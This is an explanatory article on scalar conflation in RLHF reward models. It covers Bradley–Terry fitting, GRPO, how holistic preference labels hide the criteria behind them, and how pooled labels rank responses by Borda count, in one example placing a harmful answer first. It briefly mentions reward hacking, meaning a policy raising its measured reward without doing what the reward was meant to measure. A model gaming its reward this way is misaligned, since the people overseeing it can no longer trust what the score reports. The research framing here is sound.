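# Scalar Conflation in Pairwise Reward Models

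## How comparisons become a single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or explaining things clearly. It relies on a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train the reward model on many comparisons. In each one, an annotator (a person, or often another language model) marked the better of two responses. The annotator may have based the choice on criteria such as safety, accuracy, empathy or style. Scalar conflation is the merging of several criteria into one reward number, so that nobody can tell from the number which of them produced it.

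### From a verdict to a trained model

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. In two curt lines, Response A says no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and tells them to ask a pharmacist. Response B is warm and well organised and gives sensible advice about rest and ice, but doesn't mention the bleeding risk. An annotator picks A. The dataset stores the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice. That choice is a holistic label, meaning it records which response was better overall but not why.

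The modern way of training on such labels comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained an agent to maximise it. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward. People could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Pairs they couldn't compare were left out of the training data.

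Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36) and fitted a reward model to the pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the language model being trained, so that the reward model scored its responses higher. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

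Training with a single reward score worked very well for InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the score kept enough information to produce this result, despite what it lost.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The step from ticks to numbers uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Give every item a positive strength $p$, and let the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^r$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B for prompt $x$ becomes

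$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. The gap in Elo points between two players predicts who will win, while the absolute level is a convention.

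To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. With the scores above, a tick next to A costs 0.37 and a tick next to B would cost 1.17. Training on the A label widens the gap a little. Training on a B label narrows it, with a bit more than twice the force, since that label was the more surprising one.

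The scorer is usually a language model with one small part added. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the common design, in which a linear layer takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and response at the last token, a long list of numbers, and outputs a single number. The internal representation may well carry information about both safety and tone, but the loss uses only the final number and has no term for the annotator's reason.

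A reward model also doesn't need any of those reasons to predict verdicts about as well as one could hope. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy.

### Why pairs, and not marks out of ten

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they did not report measuring this. They separately tested whether comparisons are easier to fit than total reward, using perfect feedback from a program. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

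*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly clean test of whether people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them, though it used paintings rather than text. Fifteen experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings twice, once with marks from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 marks, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for the comparisons when they equalised the number of judgements.

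A pairwise comparison ranks two responses without rating either one, so an annotator may choose A even when both are terrible. It also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred A. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticizes pairwise comparisons on these grounds and proposes asking people what they would pay for the better response, though it concedes that annotators often don't know how to put a number on quality. Some interfaces do collect the strength of a preference on a graded scale, but according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

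Comparing items in pairs does not by itself merge criteria. A single mark out of ten merges them as thoroughly as an overall comparison does, and a comparison can cover just one criterion if raters are asked for that. Zhao and colleagues' experts, for example, compared paintings separately on brush technique, coloration, composition and artistic conception, as well as overall.

### What the policy does with the score

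A popular method for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each with the reward model, then normalizes each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with normalized scores above zero more likely and those with scores below zero less likely.

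Subtracting the mean score suits a reward model fitted to comparisons, as *DeepSeekMath* notes. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, and subtracting the mean removes only an arbitrary offset.

One could compare the responses in a group directly instead of scoring them, but this takes more computation. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, counts $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons for a group of $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which would mean 2,016 comparisons per prompt instead of 64 scores. Comparing every response with one reference response takes much less computation, but the reward then depends on which reference was drawn.

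This is an argument for evaluating each response once, and it would still be computationally feasible to score 64 responses on five criteria each. The update requires a single number because GRPO has to make each response either more or less likely, and that number determines which.

### Where the name comes from

In *ProMedical*, an April 2026 paper on aligning medical chatbots, Geng, Huang and colleagues write that relying on scalar rewards often hides the rationale behind preference labels, "a phenomenon known as scalar conflation". They cite no source for the phrase, and searches of the preprint literature and the wider web turn up no earlier use of it, so it may not be an established term.

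The idea is older. Two months earlier, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Rubric System* that scalar reward models compress many-sided preferences into "a single opaque score". They blamed this for brittleness and for reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes scalar reward models as simple and efficient but limited in expressivity. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that reinforcement learning in general should use several explicit objectives. They were responding to a paper by David Silver and others, which argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence.

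Lambert traces the wish to put all human wants on one scale back to Bentham and earlier. He argues that RLHF relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert thinks the preferences in RLHF data satisfy essentially none of the axioms. They change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes intransitive, and have many dimensions that are reduced to one number. The objection about dimensions seems weaker to me than the rest.

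 It is possible to care about both safety and tone and still trade them off consistently, and the theorem allows one number for that.

A score of 1.2 does not show how much of it came from accuracy and how much from tone. That is true of any single number and needs no experiment. Geng and colleagues make the stronger claim that this does damage. They write that models trained on holistic labels come to conflate safety with surface fluency. That is an empirical claim, and it could be false even where the first is true.

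"Conflation" also has an unrelated technical meaning in this literature. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the term for a reward function that mixes the reward for reaching a goal with the value of being well placed to reach it, as in rewarding a chess player for capturing pieces as well as for winning. This can occur even with only one criterion.

### Three places where criteria can merge

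Conflation can happen in the label itself. The annotator of the ibuprofen question weighed a missing warning against a kind manner and gave one verdict. Ouyang and colleagues found that their criteria could conflict, for instance when a user asked for something harmful. They prioritized helpfulness in training but had labelers prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore choose different responses under the two policies, and neither choice would show which policy applied. For evaluation, the team also collected separate judgements on each output, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice. Collecting separate judgements is therefore feasible, but the reward model's loss did not use them.

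Conflation can also arise in the reward model, even if no annotator mixes criteria. Suppose half the annotators judge the ibuprofen pair only on accuracy and choose A, while the other half judge it only on warmth and choose B. If the developer pools the labels without recording which criterion each one reflects, the reward model has to fit one score per response to both sets, and the best-fitting difference between the two scores is zero. The difference would also be zero if every annotator had found the responses equally good and tossed a coin.

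A developer can score accuracy and warmth separately and still conflate them by adding the scores to get the final reward. If response A gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, and response B gets the reverse, both total 1.2 and GRPO treats them alike. This is common even among methods built to avoid a single opaque score. Many of them use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, but Jia and colleagues observe that in most cases the training signal is still a weighted sum of the results. Geng and colleagues also combine their separate scores into one reward before training the policy.

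*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers a proof that such a sum varies less between responses than the scores for the separate groups of criteria, as long as the groups are not perfectly correlated. This holds if the groups vary about equally, but it cannot hold for a criterion on which every response scores the same. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which reverses any uniform shrinkage, but no rescaling can break the tie between A and B.

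Fixing the problem in one of these places does not fix it in the others. Separate labels for accuracy and warmth do not help if they all train one score without naming the criterion. A reward model with a separate output for each criterion still needs labels that tell the criteria apart. Merging in the final reward is the mildest case in one respect, because the separate scores still exist and a developer can inspect them and change the aggregation rule that combines them into one reward. But even an excellent rule, such as a veto on any answer that omits a dangerous interaction, cannot be applied when the data record only that raters preferred answer A.

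## What one preference label leaves out

A simple model of the annotator shows how little a holistic label contains. Suppose the annotator scores each response on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and adds up the results. If $s_k(A)$ is A's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1, the annotator picks A when

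$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(A)-s_k(B)\big) > 0$$

and B when the sum is negative. The dataset keeps the sign of this sum, but not its size, the weights or the scores.

Decision theorists call this the additive value model. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used model of preferences. Its main condition is that people can compare two options without knowing the value of anything on which the options agree. An annotator who cares about warmth only when an answer is accurate enough breaks this condition, because they can't choose between two equally accurate answers that differ in warmth without knowing how accurate both are. Real annotators may well be more complicated than the model, but even annotators who follow it perfectly produce ambiguous labels.

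### One pair, several explanations

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for safety, 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for empathy, while response B scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. B is much more empathetic and slightly more accurate, but it contains an unsafe passage. The table shows how five annotators would label the pair.

| Annotator | Safety weight | Accuracy weight | Empathy weight | A's total minus B's | Label |
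|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.21 | A |
| Puts empathy first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.23 | B |
| Ignores safety | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 | B |
| Puts safety first, but misses the unsafe passage and scores B's safety at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.09 | B |
| Puts safety slightly ahead of empathy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.03 | B |

A developer who knew the reasons for the four B labels would treat them differently. The missed passage is a mistake that someone should correct, and ignoring safety probably calls for better instructions. Putting empathy first may be a reasonable judgement for some prompts. But the training loss is the same for all four labels.

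If we treat all ways of dividing the weight among the three criteria as equally likely before seeing the label, a B label rules out only 38% of them. Some of the remaining 62% give safety more than half the weight. The label could also come from random error. If the totals were Bradley–Terry scores, the annotator who puts safety first would still pick B about 45% of the time, because a lead of 0.21 is small on that scale.

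### When many labels can recover the weights

Thousands of labels can reveal a lot about the weights, even though one label reveals little. Market researchers rely on this in conjoint analysis. They show people descriptions of products that differ in several attributes, such as a car's price and range, and estimate from the choices how much each attribute is worth. Political scientists do the same with imaginary candidates. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) starts from the problem that classical survey experiments can't identify which parts of a bundle influenced people. Conjoint experiments can, because they vary the parts separately.

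The same approach would work for chatbot responses if the criterion scores were known. Suppose two responses are equally accurate, but one is 0.3 safer and the other is 0.2 more empathetic. An annotator who picks the safer one must weight safety at least two-thirds as heavily as empathy. A different pair gives a different inequality, and with enough varied pairs, only a small range of weights satisfies them all. Real annotators are inconsistent, so an analyst would estimate the weights by fitting a logistic regression to the choices instead of solving inequalities.

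Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which this kind of inference is reliable. The two most relevant here are that every combination of the features that influence preferences occurs in the data, and that the analyst leaves none of those features out. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and ordinary preference data often don't meet them.

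**Criteria that move together.** If two responses always differ by the same amount $d$ in safety and in empathy, the weighted sum becomes

$$(w_{\text{safety}}+w_{\text{empathy}})\,d + w_{\text{accuracy}}\,d_{\text{accuracy}},$$

where $d_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the difference in accuracy. Only the total of the safety and empathy weights appears in it, so no number of labels can show how that total divides between the two.

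Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give an example from robotics. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and in every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly using only colour, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues collect a short reason with each label, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the model to account for the preference through features that match the reason. When they changed the correlations at test time, their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods they compared it with.

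Criteria for text are rarely perfectly correlated, but partial correlation also does harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores on several criteria. They simulated an annotator who weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the labels without the criterion scores. When the two criteria had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs with the same correlation but only 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. The training correlation is realistic, since it is 0.63 in the full dataset.

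Not all of that drop comes from the correlation in training. With no correlation in training, accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5%, so a correlation of 0.6 accounts for about three of the eight points lost. More worrying, I'd argue, is that 

accuracy on familiar pairs barely changed (it was 67.6% even at a correlation of 0.9), so a developer who tested only on such pairs wouldn't notice the problem. More data would help, since the correlation isn't perfect.

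Ordinary preference data contain no criterion scores, and an analyst who adds them later may miss a criterion. Suppose the analyst scores safety and accuracy but not empathy, and that empathy falls by 1.2 points for every point that safety rises, as it does between A and B. For the annotator who puts empathy first, the estimated safety weight would be $0.2 - 1.2\times 0.5 = -0.4$. The analyst would mistake this annotator's preference for empathy for a preference for unsafe answers. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

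Recording raters' criteria helps predict their overall choices. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech clips on five named qualities as well as overall. A model that used the five judgements predicted 92.1% of the overall choices, which was no better than weighting the five equally. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the five qualities were the raters' complete or actual reasons. A rater who liked a clip overall may have favoured it on every quality because of that overall preference.

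**The weights can change with the prompt.** Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. The importance of safety and empathy can also vary. Suppose an annotator uses weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for questions about medicines and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for questions about grief. With equal numbers of each, the average weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under these averages, B scores 0.01 higher than A, which is the wrong result for the question about medicines. A reward model could learn both sets of weights because the prompt is part of its input, but it would need enough varied pairs for each kind of prompt.

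### Scores imply a ranking, but a ranking does not imply scores

Anyone who has the criterion scores and the weights can work out which response wins. Nobody can work backwards from the winner to the scores. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about rubrics. If $z_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the overall score is

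$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a correct final answer has a weight of 2 and sound reasoning has a weight of 1. A correct answer with no reasoning scores 0.67, so it beats both a well-reasoned wrong answer, which scores 0.33, and a response that fails both criteria, which scores 0. The label is the same in both cases, although the losing responses have different faults. With six such criteria, each response can have any of 64 patterns of passes and failures, so a pair has 4,096 possible combinations, but the only possible labels are a win for one side or a tie.

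A small audit by Xie and colleagues suggests that agreement on rankings can hide disagreement about criteria. Members of the research team checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 responses, with six criteria each. Their weighted agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9% on individual criteria but 96% on which response in a pair was better. They disagreed on only two of the 50 pairs, a sample so small that the gap between the percentages is only suggestive.

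The implied ranking matches the annotator's actual preference only if the criteria cover everything the annotator cares about and the weights are right. Numerical scores also add noise. When Zhao and colleagues had experts mark paintings from 1 to 5, one expert's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's marks that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A 4 from one expert may therefore mean something quite different from a 4 from another, even though it looks more informative than a tick.

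### What a forced choice erases

So far we have assumed that the annotator can reduce the criteria to one total. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who hold several priorities and can't always resolve conflicts between them. The paper's model adds up the evidence for each option separately, instead of immediately subtracting one from the other.

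In the example above, an annotator with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has 0.20 of evidence for A from safety and 0.21 for B from accuracy and empathy together. The annotator has strong reasons on both sides and may feel torn. With two almost identical responses, the same annotator might have 0.01 of evidence for one and 0.02 for the other, and probably doesn't care which one wins. The difference is 0.01 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same nearly even odds.

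Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference. In their model, a person is indifferent when the total evidence is below some threshold, and conflicted when there is plenty of evidence but the difference between the sides is small relative to the total. They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which neither state can occur and each priority can be applied to one case without regard to any other.

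Some evidence suggests that people experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews in which people compared possible kidney recipients, with three comparisons per interview. They found signs of indecision in 18 interviews, and in eight of those the signs appeared in at least two comparisons. They counted hedging and self-correction as signs, though, so some of these people may have been thinking aloud rather than stuck.

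Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't reveal how common indecision is. As with the pooled labels for the ibuprofen question, an even split may come from two firm camps or from undecided people choosing at random. It may also come from annotators who waver from one day to the next, and more labels of the same kind don't help distinguish these cases. Letting annotators abstain reveals how many are undecided, and asking the same annotators twice reveals lasting disagreement between them. Pooling labels from different people also hides how the values they place on different options are correlated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, show that pairwise data are insufficient for learning these correlations.

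### Priorities that no single comparison can reveal

Safety, accuracy and empathy are qualities of a single response, but some priorities concern how a system behaves across many cases, such as treating similar people alike or making sure that nobody gets too little. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons that each cover only one case can miss these priorities completely.

In the simplest example, a rule has to give each of two equally valuable goods to person *a* or person *b*. Suppose the respondent mainly wants an equal split but also slightly favours *a*, a relative. A researcher asks who should get the first good. An equal split requires giving it to *a* if *b* gets the second good, and to *b* if *a* does. The question doesn't specify who gets the second good, so these two considerations cancel out and the respondent picks *a*. The respondent picks *a* for the second good for the same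 reason, and a standard learner concludes that *a* should get both.

If the respondent weights equality at 0.9 and family at 0.1, an equal split scores 0.95 by their own priorities, while the learned rule scores 0.10. Asking the respondent more questions of this kind doesn't help, because they would give the same answers whether they weighted equality at 0 or 0.9.

A priority has no effect on the answers only when the cancellation is exact. Otherwise the answers carry some information about it, but a standard learner can misinterpret that information. Suppose the respondent wants *a* to get 55% of the goods and *b* 45%. Leaving *a* with nothing is then slightly worse than leaving *b* with nothing, so the respondent leans towards *a* on each question, and the learner again gives everything to *a*.

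These proofs assume that the respondent treats all the possibilities for the other cases evenly. Someone who knew that *b* had already received a good could express a preference for equality by choosing *a*. A researcher could also ask people to compare whole rules, or ask them what their priorities are, which is what Flanigan and Si recommend. Their examples are about allocating scarce goods, but the problem should also arise for chatbots. An annotator who wants men and women to get equally careful medical advice can't express that by comparing two answers to one prompt.

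### What "undecided" adds

Letting annotators say they are undecided helps a learner discard unreliable labels, and it can also narrow down the weights much more than a choice of A or B. A label of B implies only that the weighted sum is negative, but if the annotator is torn, the sum must be close to zero.

Auriau and colleagues study a more precise version of this idea. They note that a set of preference examples is generally compatible with infinitely many additive models. One can instead ask what price would make a car with a 400 km range exactly as attractive to someone as a €30,000 car with a 200 km range. In their example, a commuter answers €34,000 and a long-distance traveller answers €43,000, but nobody records who gave which answer. They prove that a finite number of such questions can identify both people's value functions if the answers are error-free and the functions are made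 of straight segments with known breakpoints. Annotators can't adjust the empathy of a chatbot's answer as easily as the price of a car, so "undecided" is a more practical option.

Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates described by five features, and a learning algorithm tried to recover the weights on those features. In the first simulations, people had to choose even when they were undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important decisive feature, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost on average only 0.5–2.6% of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, but in the worst cases they lost 17–39% of the largest possible gap. A reward model could therefore make good choices most of the time while giving a misleading picture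 of what people care about.

Next, they let people answer "undecided". At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, which were a demanding baseline because they followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The error was highest, at 0.34, when the undecided answers were thrown away. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they left out pairs that people couldn't compare. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" button would probably be enough for this purpose.

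The simulations favour the "undecided" option in several ways. The algorithm had access to every candidate's features, which a developer with ordinary preference data does not. It also selected informative questions, and the benefit may be smaller with randomly chosen pairs. Flanigan and Si also assumed that people report indecision honestly, but real annotators might choose "undecided" to avoid a difficult judgement. Even with these advantages, forced choices did better when indecision was most widespread. Zhao and colleagues found that experts who declared more ties between paintings tended to agree less with the consensus. They take this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality, though some of those experts may have had unusual taste.

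## What happens when labels made for different reasons are pooled

When half the labels for the ibuprofen question reflected only accuracy and the other half only warmth, pooling them gave the two responses equal scores. With an uneven split and more than two responses, the outcome is less obvious and sometimes strange.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's criterion and identity, the day of the week and random slips. In the paper's opening example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants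 out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

The mathematics is the same whether the hidden context is a person or a criterion, but the practical problems differ. In the Pell Grant example, people want different things, and the developer has to decide whose wishes count. Scalar conflation concerns a different problem, a missing record of which criterion applied to each pair. This can arise without any disagreement between people, as when one annotator judges some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness.

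Some remedies work only for disagreement between people. An annotator's identity stays the same across labels, so a developer can link labels from the same person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. But if an annotator switches between criteria, linking their labels doesn't reveal which criteria they used.

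It can also be hard to tell why labels conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Personalised models may suit real differences in values, but if people merely read the word differently, the developer should fix the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite decades of research in which people formed preferences on the spot from whatever considerations were salient. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency within individuals can therefore change the majority label, though some of these annotators may have been careless rather than switching criteria.

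### Training ranks responses by Borda count

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and annotators compare three possible answers. They judge by helpfulness in 60% of comparisons and by harmlessness in 40%, and nobody records which criterion was used.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but harmful | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 60% |
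| Safe but partial | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The partial answer has the highest average utility, which weights helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4, and the harmful answer has by far the lowest. But the harmful answer wins every comparison judged on helpfulness. That gives it 60% of its comparisons overall, and a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks it first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the alternatives. With $n$ responses,

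$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The proof looks at the point where training has minimised the loss, so that no small change to any score can reduce it further. If all pairs are equally common in the data, this requires

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a} P(a\succ b)$$

for every response $a$. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$ if it meets each alternative once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Training therefore adjusts the scores until the predicted wins match the real ones. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the response with more real wins must have the higher score.

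For the three answers above, the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They predict that the harmful answer beats the partial one 57% of the time and the refusal 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is off by three points, but together they add up to the correct total.

Reinforcement learning can magnify even a gap as small as 0.27. In theory, the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, the harmful answer gets 93% of the probability.

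The match between predicted and real wins was known long before RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, like Bradley and Terry, assumed that the labels came from a single set of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the match means when that assumption fails.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a response's Borda count as its percentile on each criterion, averaged over the criteria in proportion to how often annotators use them. The harmful answer comes last on harmlessness, and its Borda count would be the same if its harmlessness were −0.2 instead of −10. This insensitivity to extremes is bad in the Pell Grant example, where a minority cares a great deal. But they point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

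The Borda count can also rank responses differently from majority rule. In another of their examples, response A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, while B beats C in 90%. A's Borda count is 0.60 and B's is 0.65, so B ranks first even though A beats B in most comparisons and has more than twice B's average utility.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar failure without any disagreement between people or criteria. The "voters" are queries, and the alternatives are strategies for answering them. The strategy with the highest total utility isn't the best on any query, and it loses on Borda count to a strategy with a lower total.

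### When the ranking is right, and when no method can get it right

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context behaves like ordinary noise. This means that it shifts each response's utility independently, the shifts have the same distribution for every response, and there is some chance that two shifts are almost equal. Random slips might roughly meet this condition. A switch between two criteria can't, because it changes the utilities of all the responses together. In the example, it moves the harmful answer by 11 points and the refusal by none. The rankings can still agree when the condition fails, but they aren't guaranteed to.

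If one response is better than another on every criterion, a reward model trained on the pooled labels still ranks it higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives this from the theorem. The better response wins at least as often against every alternative, so its Borda count is higher.

Even this guarantee assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference when its score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous one wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

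No training method can recover average utility from the same labels. Dividing all the harmlessness scores in the table by 100 changes none of the comparisons, but the harmful answer now has an average utility of 0.56, just above the partial answer's 0.54. A method that uses only comparisons must produce the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result for unlimited comparisons by annotators who make no random errors. Halpern and colleagues explain that it also holds when annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

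This makes it harder to blame the Borda count for the bad ranking. Average utility only makes sense if helpfulness and harmlessness share a scale, and the example's figure of −10 is stipulated. A developer who wants harm to count that heavily has to specify the weight separately, because the comparisons don't contain it.

The Bradley–Terry method adds some avoidable loss. Halpern and colleagues review bounds for utilities between 0 and 1, where a parameter $\eta$ measures how reliably annotators pick the response they value more. The worst-case ratio of the best response's average utility to the Borda winner's is at least about $\eta$ and at most on the order of $\eta^2$. With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$. A method that trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward score, achieves that limit.

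Which answer wins can depend on which other responses are in the data. If we add a fourth answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a harmlessness of −5, the partial answer beats it on both criteria, which raises the partial answer's Borda count to 67%. The harmful answer stays at 60% and drops to second place, although nobody's opinion of the original three answers has changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a related weakness, that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. Language models often produce paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires a good measure of how similar two responses are.

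The example assumes that annotators choose the criterion without regard to the answers. Real annotators would probably notice a harmful answer. If they judged harmlessness in 80% of the comparisons that included it, the harmful answer would win only 20% of them and rank last. The partial answer would rank first and the refusal second, which is also the order by average utility. Pooling does the most damage when the criterion is unrelated to the reward model's input text.

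### The HH-RLHF experiment

Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset with two different instructions, so it is well suited to studying the effects of pooling. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness half, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the rejected one. The core of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

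Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Models trained on both kinds did well on both. Larger models were also less sensitive to how the two were weighted. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

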